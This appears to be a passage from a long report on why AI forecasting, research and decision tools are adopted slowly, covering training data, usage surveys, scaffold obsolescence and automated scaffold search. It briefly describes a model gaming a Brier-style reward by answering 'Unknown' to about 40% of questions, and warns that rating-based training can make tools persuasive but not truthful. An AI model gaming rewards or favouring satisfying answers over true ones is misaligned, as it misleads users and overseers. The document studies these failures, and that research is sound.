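The amount of data needed also seems modest. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a ready-made recipe that any programmer can run, uses 1,024 resolved questions. It lowered Qwen3.8-27B's Brier score from 0.200 to 0.171. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the score was back at 0.193 three-quarters of the way through training. Builders can also get more from each event by having a model forecast it on several dates, with the news available on each. Ye and colleagues did this with 1,028 events, which lowered their model's score from 0.668 to 0.626.

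Some of the best systems have no forecasting-specific training. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, sends its questions to existing commercial models, according to its maker's description to Metaculus. But the company Torchcast, whose entries led ForecastBench's preliminary rankings in July, combines commercial models with ones it trained itself, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Lightning Rod Labs' *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* (2026) puts a small trained model, Foresight-v3, in fourth place on the main leaderboard that month, with 67.7 points against 69.3 for the superforecasters.

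Missing training data therefore doesn't explain why forecasting tools arrived late. By early 2024, Halawi's team had enough resolved questions to fine-tune GPT-4, but the training improved its forecasts only slightly. Training now mainly makes good forecasts cheaper. Missing data may still hold back forecasts inside an organisation, such as whether a project will finish on time. An organisation may have few past questions of that kind, and nobody seems to have published a test of AI systems on them.

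### How far can general judgement take a tool?

Most uses lack a supply of answers like this. Forethought argues that most tools can still become fairly useful, because the underlying model already makes generally sensible judgements. Missing ground truth becomes a problem when builders try to make a tool excellent, because they can't tell which changes improve it.

The history of research assistants supports the first half of this argument. OpenScholar, using GPT-4o, did well against human experts even though nobody had trained GPT-4o to review scientific literature. Its makers needed experts to judge the result, but not thousands of perfect literature reviews for training. Developers later trained research agents on questions with short, checkable answers. This training rewards a model for finding facts but not for noticing that a whole body of studies is weak, so it may help less as reports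 get better.

Builders could get the missing data by paying people to judge a tool's outputs. Forethought expects this to become expensive relative to the rest of development as AI takes over more of the work. Suppose a tool needs $100,000 of programming and $50,000 of expert grading. If AI reduces the programming cost to $1,000, grading rises from a third of the total cost to 98%. AI judges would be cheaper, but builders would need to know whether the judges were right, and small errors in one system could grow when it was used to train the next.

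### When a satisfying answer is not a true one

Human judgement has a more serious weakness in conceptual work. Forethought says people are bad at telling in the moment whether an explanation has clarified something or only feels satisfying. Training that rewards what users find helpful could therefore make a tool more persuasive without making it more truthful. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.

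A tool that helps people think about whether an AI system could be conscious might be trained on user ratings. Some answers might explain why the main theories disagree and leave the question open, while others offer a neat criterion and a confident conclusion. If users rate the second kind higher, training will produce more of it. The ratings will rise, and developers who use them for both training and evaluation will take this as evidence of progress. Forethought warns that people could make enormous decisions based on such answers, for example by handing the future to digital minds that are not conscious, or by mistreating ones that are.

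A reward can train a model badly even when the answers are known. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model only for naming the right outcome, its stated confidence became so unreliable that it would have scored better by claiming no confidence at all. When they rewarded only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions, because an unlikely guess earned almost nothing even if it was right. Combining the two rewards reduced that share to 4%. The team could find and correct these faults because it had outcomes to check against, but a similar fault might go unnoticed in philosophy.

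Forethought offers no experiment that shows a conceptual tool drifting in this way, so we can only guess how likely this is. The mechanism is plausible, though, and people may adopt such a tool too readily because they enjoy satisfying answers. One hopeful sign is that training on forecasts also improved OpenForecaster's calibration on three benchmarks of factual knowledge and reasoning. All three have known answers, so this doesn't show that the benefit would extend to philosophy.

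### Where missing data causes a lag today

For literature synthesis, missing data mostly limits how good future tools can become. Useful assistants already exist, and the time spent checking their output is a more immediate obstacle than the shortage of exemplary reviews to train on.

Tools can produce long-term forecasts, but nobody can show that those forecasts deserve trust. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. They put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he did not give up on the idea, which his movement is spending heavily to promote, because he thought these systems were not good at forecasting such unusual events. There is no track record to show whether he was right to dismiss their forecasts. Afifi and colleagues used questions that resolved within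 90 days, and success on such short-term questions is only indirect evidence of how well a tool forecasts the long term.

Researchers can check whether long-term forecasts contradict one another, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Chandak and colleagues report in their detailed results that training reduced contradictions by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, but made them more common on the test of an event and its opposite. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass that test, so consistency checks can't replace comparing forecasts with outcomes. For long-term forecasts, missing outcome data lengthens the uptake lag, at least among users who sensibly want evidence before they rely on a forecast.

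Missing data only partly holds back tools that advise on decisions. A general model can already give useful help by listing options and pointing out risks, without any special data. But to show that following the advice leads to better results, a builder needs records of many similar decisions, preferably with some people chosen at random to receive the advice. In conceptual work, too, a model can already raise objections and suggest distinctions that a reader can judge one by one. But the lack of ground truth makes it hard to build a tool whose conclusions people could accept without following the argument themselves.

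Some of the missing data takes years to collect, no matter how fast AI improves. Forethought suggests starting now, for example by gathering people's judgements of what wise decisions look like or recording researchers' discussions as they work.

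## Do the people who could benefit want these tools?

Even a tool with excellent training data doesn't help people who never open it. They may not know what it can do, or they may find it awkward. They may also have no use for it, in which case there is no uptake lag to shorten.

### OpenAI's measure of unused ability

In January 2026, OpenAI tried to measure the capability overhang, the gap between what AI models can do and how people typically use them. It counted reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working through a problem. Among subscribers to ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan, heavy users (the 95th percentile) used seven times as many as the median user. They used almost three times as many per message, so they probably also sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

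Such ratios are hard to interpret because a few people use almost any product far more than the rest, and because some tasks, such as finding a recipe, don't require the model to reason for minutes. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it doesn't show the limit of what the tools can do.

OpenAI also reports that among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version companies buy for their staff, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried reasoning and 12% had never tried search. So more than 80% had tried each feature at least once, but we don't know how many kept using it.

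OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. That may be because their jobs give AI more to do, so the survey doesn't show that their colleagues would save as much time by using the same features.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), an essay from the same month, defines the overhang by the value people get from AI rather than by how they use it. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about one clause in a lease uses very few tokens but may get great value, which OpenAI's usage data can't measure.

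### Sensible non-use or the wrong product?

Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that the 19% who never tried data analysis may have no data to analyse. It also notes that OpenAI can't see how much people use other companies' models, and that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI. The company used the same report to promote OpenAI for Countries, its programme for selling to and working with governments. This interest is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's interpretation of the figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

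Differences between jobs can't explain all non-use, however. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about their occupations and tasks. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" because workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half have adopted it. If the work alone determined who needed AI, people doing very similar work would make similar choices. Some non-users could probably benefit, although others may have employers who forbid it or may have tried it and found it unhelpful.

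In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans says he thinks talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid saying that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning it doesn't yet meet a strong need for most people who try it. By OpenAI's figures, 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and only 5% pay. Evans doubts that a better model will help someone who can't think of anything to ask. The blank screen may be the obstacle, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

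OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, puts more of the responsibility on users. Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports his view that workers give AI tasks that are too small, such as a simple search, or too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem. His view also supports Evans's explanation, because if most users misjudge what to ask for, a better product could guide them towards tasks of the right size.

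The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar criticism of AI companies in 2024, in a comment that Willison quotes. He argued that because language models are so general, developers fooled themselves into thinking they didn't need to find product-market fit. OpenAI, for instance, took six months to release a ChatGPT app for iPhones and eight for Android phones.

### Why useful technologies can spread slowly

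Factories once arranged their machines around a steam engine, because the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. When owners replaced the engine with an electric dynamo and changed nothing else, productivity barely improved, according to History News Network's account of economic historian Paul David's work. The large gains came after owners redesigned factories to fit on a single floor, gave each worker a small motor and arranged the machines in the order the product passed through them. Workers could then start and stop their own machines, so they needed more training and different contracts.

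The first power stations opened around 1880, but a surge in American manufacturing productivity came only after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes that surge to factories redesigned around electric power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI will also take decades to transform the economy, because organisations change slowly.

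Such changes can also make a useful technology look like a failure at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2020) models what happens when firms must invest in new processes, products and skills that national accounts measure badly. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. One year, ten of them stop producing to redesign the firm's work, and output falls to 90. The next year all 100 return to production, and the new methods raise output to 112. Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. It then rises by 24%, which overstates the redesign's actual gain of 12%.

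AI tools need far less new equipment than electric factories did, and a firm can subscribe to one in minutes, but changing who makes decisions, and when, may still take years. For example, a company that sets its budget every January can't make much use of a forecast that changes in March.

Another weakness of the comparison with electricity is that we remember electricity because it succeeded. A technology with no good use would also show poor returns in its early years. So although the J-curve explains how weak results can precede large benefits, weak results are not evidence that the benefits will come.

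### How many businesses use AI?

The wording of a survey can change the reported rate of AI use more than a year of adoption does. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of those with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the share was around 30% by February 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from averages of six surveys that it reached 40.7% in early October.

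Most businesses are much smaller than that. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use among all businesses at 17% to 20% between December and early May, with about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% on 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the official series. In October an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question. The share was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% in the first after it, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

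These figures count any use in the previous two weeks, however slight. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57% of the businesses that used AI did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. They also found that workers' most common use of generative AI was writing or editing (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). The last two are close to what research assistants do, so there is some demand for that kind of help. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded, which makes all these figures less certain.

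Executives report much wider use but few benefits so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. AI was in active use at 69% of their firms, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, which fits the J-curve but could also be optimism.

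In the European Union, the share of businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, names a lack of technical expertise, data privacy and legal uncertainty as the main barriers. But the figures on barriers cover only the 11.1% of firms that had considered AI and decided against it, according to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. Nearly 70% of firms had neither used AI nor considered it, and the survey doesn't show whether they have no need for AI or haven't looked into it.

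Businesses' stated plans to use AI have become a fairly good guide to what they do. In a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Businesses had been too optimistic in 2023, when they expected use to grow by more than 25% in six months but it grew by 14%.

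*Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites PNC Bank card data in which about 2% of American households paid for a generative AI subscription, compared with 5% that spent money on sports betting and about 25% that paid for streaming. The number of subscribers had more than doubled in a year. Households that don't pay may still want the product, since free chatbots are good enough for many purposes. But with so few paying, a company with a specialised tool for the public can't count on subscriptions to cover its costs.

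### Who has a reason to pay for forecasts?

Sales figures for AI forecasts are scarce, but traders have the simplest reason to buy or build a forecaster, because accurate forecasts can make them money. The investment firm Bridgewater, for example, developed the AIA Forecaster. Suppose a prediction market contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. If a trader's forecaster correctly puts the chance at 66%, the expected profit is 6 cents per contract, or $300 on 5,000 contracts, which is far more than the cost of an $8 forecast. The trader can also soon tell from their profits whether the forecaster works.

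For most other people, a forecast is only worth paying for if it could change a decision. Suppose a town can spend $1 million on a flood barrier that would prevent $5 million of damage if the river floods. It should build the barrier if the chance of a flood is above 20%. A better forecast that raises the estimate from 35% to 45% is worth nothing to the town, which would have built the barrier anyway. If the forecast raises the estimate from 15% to 25%, the town decides to build and gains 0.25 × $5 million − $1 million = $250,000 on average. Tournaments reward accuracy on every question, including the many where it wouldn't change anyone's plans.

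Even a top tournament score leaves a lot of uncertainty. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) notes that superforecasters typically score 68.9 on ForecastBench, where 100 is perfect foresight. Someone would get the same score by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened. This may be about as good as anyone can do on hard questions, but an official who hoped to learn what will happen may still be disappointed.

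Harford also argues that people often benefit from making a forecast, as well as from the final number. Scenario planning makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. Someone who only receives a finished forecast misses these benefits. They matter more for a decision that a whole cabinet has to understand and defend than for a routine question such as next month's petrol price.

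There is little public evidence that governments rely on AI forecasts. Alexander writes that politicians are hard to convince but that it is easy to interest rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that are heavily involved in AI safety and could use forecasts to decide on policies and grants. However, they most want forecasts about AI itself, one of the subjects where forecasters have done worst. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year.

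### What would happen if we did this?

Decision-makers usually want to know what will happen if they choose one option rather than another. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some condition is met, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the opposition wins an election. Several companies already offer such forecasts.

The AI systems that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested in late 2025 did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the concept, according to Alexander. The experts he spoke to a year later expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden switch to full competence. They believed AI was still worse at such questions than top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The 2025 result is too old to describe current systems, but it is a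 good reason not to assume that a high score on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know about cause and effect. Suppose that the following figures are correct, and that the winner of the election has no effect on the economy:

| Before the election | Chance of this | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a bad economy next year, whoever wins |
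|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| No recession | 50% | 40% | 20% |

When the opposition wins, there has been a recession two times out of three, so the chance of a bad economy next year is ⅔ × 70% + ⅓ × 20% ≈ 53%. When it loses, there has been a recession only one time in four, so the chance is ¼ × 70% + ¾ × 20% ≈ 33%. The forecasts differ because recessions help the opposition win and also tend to last, but a voter who sees the two numbers might conclude that the opposition harms the economy.

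A forecaster can fix this by splitting the question further. Among the cases with a recession, the chance of a bad economy is 70% whoever wins, which correctly shows that the winner makes no difference. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this for many background conditions at once, which would be an absurd amount of work for people. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Forecasting each one would cost about $8,200 at the $8 that FutureSearch's system charged him for one answer, although a cheaper system might be good enough. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters. At least one company already tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

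Such studies are difficult because only one option happens. If the opposition loses, nobody can score a forecast of what would have followed its victory. FRI's researchers are avoiding this problem by using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times, then compare the outcomes with what an AI system predicted. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the experiment could show how much less accurate AI systems are on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

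### Why markets may undersupply public tools

Suppose a careful forecast of how a bus subsidy would affect traffic costs $50,000 to produce and would save each of 300 towns $2,000. It is worth $600,000 in total, twelve times its cost, but no town would pay more than $2,000 for it. If one town buys the forecast and publishes it, the other 299 can read it for free. A company that depends on sales may therefore never make it. Economists call such a forecast a public good, because many people can share it and it is hard to keep from those who haven't paid.

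The people who choose a tool may also differ from the people who benefit. Better policy mainly helps citizens, while the official who buys a forecast has to find the money and explain any decision that goes against the forecast. Tools for public deliberation have the same problem, which helps explain why they have mostly stayed in trials.

Customer demand can affect which questions prediction markets offer. Alexander writes that these markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they must refund everyone's money if the condition isn't met, and partly because such questions attract fewer customers than sports gambling. AI forecasters avoid the refunds and can answer a question that interests only one person. Someone still has to pay for research into how good the answers are, and FRI, a research organisation rather than a vendor, is doing much of it.

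This argument has limits. Developers of general models already pay for most of the ability that a public tool needs, because business customers want it too. Anyone with an unpopular product can also say that the market ignores its public benefits, so the claim is convincing only if there is some evidence that people would make better decisions with the tool.

### Telling weak demand from a poor product

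One sign of demand is what people already pay for. The UK government pays analysts to work through consultation responses, so it clearly needs summaries, and low use of a summarising tool would point to a fault in the tool or in how officials buy it. Few governments hold even conventional civic assemblies, which suggests that demand for deliberation itself is weak. Demand for forecasting is less certain. Human superforecasters are slow and expensive, so officials who ignored them may have been put off by the price or the wait. AI has now removed most of the expense and delay. If officials still don't ask for forecasts in a few years, price and speed were probably not the main obstacles.

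An experiment would give a faster answer. A ministry could randomly divide its policy staff into three groups, all with free access and the same training. The first group would get a forecaster in a chat window. The second would get the same model inside the template they use for policy advice, with suggested questions and links to evidence. The third would get a chat window with a stronger model. If only the second group still used the tool after six months, the interface was the problem. If the third group used it much more than the first, Evans would be wrong about better models, at least for these users. If all three groups stopped, the staff probably didn't need forecasts or couldn't act on them. The ministry would also need to check whether the advice improved, since people can enjoy a tool that doesn't help them.

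Without such an experiment, low use of an early product is weak evidence that people don't want a better one, as ChatGPT's unexpected success showed.

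## When is it sensible to wait for the next model?

Even a builder with eager customers may put off making a tool, because the next model might do the same job with a simple prompt. Whether waiting is sensible depends on how long the tool would take to build and how soon newer models would make it unnecessary.

### How long does a scaffold stay ahead?

Suppose a scaffold improves results as much as s months of progress in models, and takes b months to build. If the builder starts today, the tool is ready in b months, and newer models with a simple prompt catch up in s months. If the scaffold does nothing for those newer models, the tool is ahead for

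s − b months

A tool that takes three months to build would keep six months of the nine-month lead that Metaculus estimated for the best forecasting bots.

If models improve twice as fast, as METR estimates Anthropic's now do on well-specified tasks, the scaffold adds as much accuracy as before, but newer models catch up in 4.5 months. Building it still takes three months, so the tool is ahead for 1.5 months instead of six. If models improved three times as fast, they would catch up by the time the tool was built. A scaffold that costs $60,000 and earns $20,000 a month while it is ahead brings in $120,000 at the original pace and $30,000 at double the pace.

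The result changes if the scaffold carries over, meaning it improves each new model as much as it improved the old one. The builder then switches to every new model on release, and the tool keeps its advantage over a simple prompt. The tool earns back its $60,000 after three months of use at either pace. The income may still stop eventually, because customers won't pay for extra accuracy once a simple prompt is good enough.

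Most scaffolds fall somewhere in between. In forecasting, for example, search and averaging have carried over better than corrections for hedging.

### Faster computers and faster starships

Researchers worked out similar problems for other technologies long before language models. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when it pays to delay a long calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job takes N months on today's computer, and someone waits w months to buy a faster one, the job finishes after

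w + N × 2^(−w/18) months

A computer bought a month later is about 4% faster. Waiting that month makes a job finish sooner only if the job would otherwise take more than 26 months to run, so shorter jobs should start immediately. In the paper's example, a job that would take 41.2 months on a computer bought now should start after a year. It then takes 26 months and finishes about three months earlier than if it had started at once.

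The same formula applies to a builder whose work gets faster as AI improves. If building times halved every six months, the threshold for waiting would be about 8.7 months instead of 26, so a three-month project should still start today. The calculation leaves out what users lose by not having the tool while they wait, which is another reason to start. It also assumes that progress will continue, but *Simulations* (2012), which restates the argument, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If the better model comes late, a builder who waited for it gains nothing from the delay.

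Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied this reasoning to voyages in which a later, faster ship might overtake an earlier one. At 150 kilometres a second, the trip to Barnard's Star takes about 12,000 years. If achievable speeds double every century, travellers can wait 690 years and then make the trip in 100, according to the paper's figures as quoted on the blog Centauri Dreams. But there is a best time to leave, and waiting beyond it means arriving later. Kennedy calls the temptation to keep postponing an "incentive trap", and argues that it is irrational to wait for a breakthrough that probably won't come. This argument is weaker for AI, because a much better model may be only months away.

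A reader of the blog objected that waiting works only for people who don't make the technology. If every buyer had waited for faster computers, no sales would have funded their development. One start-up can postpone a forecasting tool without delaying the next model, because other customers fund the model. But if every builder of forecasting tools waits, nobody learns what users need or how to test whether a tool provides it.

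Uncertainty can also make it sensible to wait, even when a project looks profitable. Someone who makes an irreversible investment gives up the chance to learn more first, and economists call the value of that chance "option value". *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) calculates that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

In a simplified case that ignores building time, suppose a scaffold costs $100,000 and a new model is due in three months. The scaffold would earn $20,000 before then. There is a 50% chance that the new model makes it unnecessary, and otherwise it earns another $200,000. The expected profits are:

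- build now: $20,000 + 0.5 × $200,000 − $100,000 = $20,000
- wait, and build only if the new model falls short: 0.5 × ($200,000 − $100,000) = $50,000

The builder should wait unless those first three months are worth more than $50,000. The case for waiting is much weaker for work that will be useful whatever the new model can do, such as collecting data to test it.

### Building for a model that does not exist yet

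Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, recommends starting early and designing for a future model. Claude Code itself began partly as an attempt to use abilities that models already had. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he describes a "product overhang", in which a model can do something but nobody has built a product that uses that ability.

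Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and wrote a small chat program to learn how its API worked. It ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so he didn't have to design an interface. He let the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run commands on his computer and asked it what music he was listening to. To his surprise, it wrote a script that looked up the answer in his music player. He began giving the prototype to his team about two days after making it, and the next day he found a colleague writing code with it, as he told the podcast Lightcone (2026).

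The story is weaker evidence of a build lag than it first seems. Cherny told Lightcone that the model was "not very good at coding yet", and that he mostly used the tool to automate routine commands. When Claude Code became public in February 2025, it wrote perhaps 10% of his code. By May 2026, he hadn't written a line of code for more than six months. So the early model could already run commands for programmers, but Cherny was betting that later models would do most of the programming.

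The build lag therefore depends on the use. For a tool that runs commands, it was about eight months, from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to the public launch. There was no lag at launch for a tool that writes most of a programmer's code, because no model was good enough yet.

Cherny advises founders to build for the model of six months from now, because a rival who does so will overtake a product designed for today's. In the small model above, a builder who starts three months before a suitable model appears can finish on its release day, so the tool is ahead for all nine months instead of six. But the expected ability may arrive late or not at all.

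That risk is smaller inside an AI company. In an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu says the team often meets Anthropic's researchers to discuss what the next generation of models should be able to do. Builders outside the company have to guess. Anthropic also sells the models, so it benefits when other companies plan their products around the next one.

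A customer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial software company Ramp, gives similar advice in Anthropic's *Office Hours*. He says his team builds for three to six months ahead and has repeatedly removed scaffolds that newer models made unnecessary. But he adds that the product also has to work today, because otherwise Ramp won't have a business.

### How much of a scaffold expires?

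Cherny estimates that scaffolding improves performance by perhaps 10 to 20% in a given field, and that the next model then wipes out the gain. He told Lightcone that no part of Claude Code was more than six months old. These are a programmer's impressions, not measurements, but they fit the finding that recent coding models score about the same in most scaffolds.

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. For example, chess researchers tried to encode how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same happened in Go about 20 years later.

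Cherny sums up the lesson as "never bet against the model", which goes further than Sutton does. Sutton writes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and his examples took decades to play out, so on his timescale anyone who needs a tool this year has a short-term need. Some scaffolds also use the methods Sutton favours. A forecaster that searches more widely or averages more runs uses more computation, whereas a prompt with 40 rules about how to reason is an attempt to write down human knowledge.

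Claude Code is a documented case of rules becoming unnecessary with newer models. Anthropic removed over 80% of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a product sends to the model along with a user's request, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that it did so "with no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* also claims an improvement, which Anthropic's article does not confirm.

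One of the old rules was that the model should write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. This prevented many incorrect comments by older models, but it was wrong for complicated code that needed a longer explanation. In the new prompt, the rule is to match the style of the surrounding code.

The 80% figure overstates how much of the prompt became useless. Anthropic moved the instructions for reviewing and checking code into separate files that the model opens when it needs them, and moved some advice about tools into the descriptions of those tools. Wu told Willison that older models still get the full prompt.

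Outdated instructions can worsen a model's performance as well as waste space. In OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, which Willison quotes, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut costs by 33 to 67%. Cherny calls it "hobbling" when a product stops a model from doing what it is capable of. According to The AI Corner, his team deletes the whole prompt at each model release, watches where the model fails and puts back only the lines that fix those failures.

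It is hard to predict which parts of a tool will become obsolete. Cherny told Lightcone that a year earlier he would have expected the terminal version of Claude Code to last three more months, but it was still in use. He also expected plan mode, in which the model proposes a plan before it writes any code, to be short-lived. In February 2026 he thought the need for it might end within a month, but Anthropic was still describing how it worked in July.

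Plan mode also shows why a scaffold that takes little time to build can be worth building now, even if it will be useful for only a few weeks. The mode adds one sentence to the prompt, telling the model not to write code yet. Cherny built it in about 30 minutes, and by February he was starting about 80% of his sessions in it.

### What lasts longer than a model

Prompts are only part of a tool, and the other parts tend to last longer.

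| Part of the tool | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Instructions that correct a model's mistakes | Often unnecessary, sometimes harmful |
| Corrections to its probabilities | The builder has to test them again |
| Access to data, and limits on what the model may do | Still needed, perhaps in a simpler form |
| Evaluations (sets of test tasks) | Useful until the tasks become too easy |
| Records of outcomes and expert judgements | Still useful, unless the new model has seen the answers |
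| Users' habits and trust | Carry over if the new model proves at least as reliable |

Evaluations make it much easier to benefit from the next model. Wu told Willison that her team builds them mainly so that a new model can be a "drop-in replacement". The team runs the whole set on both models and switches if the new one is better. Wu also said that customers take a long time to build good evaluations, and that better software wouldn't solve this problem. A builder who waits for the next model without preparing evaluations will therefore have no quick way to tell whether it is good enough.

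Learning when to trust an AI system also takes time. Anthropic's Claude Code team spent more than six months learning when it could let one review code without a human. At first, people checked everything. The team then dropped human review for files where the system caught every problem, but kept it for the most critical parts of the product. When a faulty change caused an incident, the team added that change to its evaluations so that later versions of the system would have to catch it. A better model might shorten this process, but the team would still need a record of the model's successes and failures before relying on it.

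These lasting parts change the calculation in the small model. Suppose that two of the three months of building go into evaluations and data access, and one into prompts. The builder's next version needs only new prompts, which take one month, so even at the faster pace of progress it is ahead for 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 months instead of 1.5. A rival who waited still has all three months of work to do.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends high-quality datasets over scaffolds for a particular model, because the data depends less on how today's models work. It accepts that better models or ordinary market forces may soon outweigh any head start, but argues that even a brief one can be vital if it comes when people face a major challenge.

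Suppose a health ministry has to choose its response to an epidemic in month five. A forecasting tool that is ready in month three can inform that choice, even if a better chatbot makes the tool obsolete by month nine. If no important decision falls within those six months, the head start is worth little. Nobody knows in advance when an epidemic will start, so this is a reason to have some tools ready even when each version will soon be out of date.

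### When everyone waits

Waiting can make sense for every builder and still be bad for users. Suppose a tool costs $150,000 to build and is worth $50,000 a month to its users, who pay $20,000 a month for it. The builder expects that after six months a rival will copy the design, add a newer model and take all the customers. Six months of income comes to $120,000, so the builder would lose $30,000 and waits. The users miss out on $300,000 of benefits, twice the cost of building the tool.

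After the next release, every builder will face the same decision again, because another model is always on the way. This is close to Kennedy's incentive trap, except that the threat of being overtaken doesn't fade at a known date. A customer could give a builder reason to stop waiting by signing a one-year contract worth $240,000.

But customers may also prefer to wait. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found empirical support for the economist Nathan Rosenberg's argument that expected improvements strongly influence buyers of new technology. An office that expects a much better research assistant in six months has a reason to put off training its staff on the current one. Such delays lengthen the uptake lag and make the tool less attractive to build.

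If builders wait for the next model, how long users go without a tool depends on whether that model can replace it. If users need only a more accurate forecast, and an ordinary chatbot will provide it in nine months, they go without it for at most nine months. The delay has no such limit if the tool needs something that no model release supplies, such as access to a council's records or a tested way of checking the results. Builders who put off this work because they expect it to become obsolete as prompts do can leave users without a tool through many generations of models.

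No study seems to have measured how often builders hold back for this reason. OpenAI neglected its chat project in 2022 because it was distracted rather than because it had decided to wait, so that isn't a clear example. Cherny and Sengottuvelu describe companies that keep releasing products while they prepare for the next model. Both companies also use their own tools every day, so they benefit from an early version even if no customer pays for it. A start-up that makes a tool for town councils doesn't get that benefit.

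## Will agents that build their own tools remove the lag?

If an AI agent could build a tool in a day, builders would have little reason to wait for the next model. A scaffold with a nine-month lead would keep nearly all of that lead, because building it would take only a day. People could also make tools that no company would find profitable, such as a forecaster for a single town council.

Agents can help in three ways. Suppose a charity wants to know each month which of its grantees will probably miss their targets. It could ask a general agent, which would decide what to look up and calculate, then answer. It could pay for an automated scaffold search, in which software writes and tests many versions of a forecasting scaffold and keeps the best. Or it could ask a coding agent for a complete application, with a form for new grants, a record of past forecasts and a page for the board.

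Most of the published experiments are about scaffold search. There is some evidence on general agents and very little on complete applications.

### How software searches for a better scaffold

A scaffold search repeats four steps:

1. A coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier scaffolds and writes a new one.
2. The new scaffold runs on a set of practice tasks, with the underlying model unchanged.
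3. A program scores the results.
4. The system saves the code, score and logs, and the coding agent starts again.

After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers test the best scaffold, ideally on tasks that the search has not used.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) lists two well-known predecessors. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, first released in 2024), a language model wrote new agents as code, drawing on its earlier discoveries. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), an agent modified its own program.

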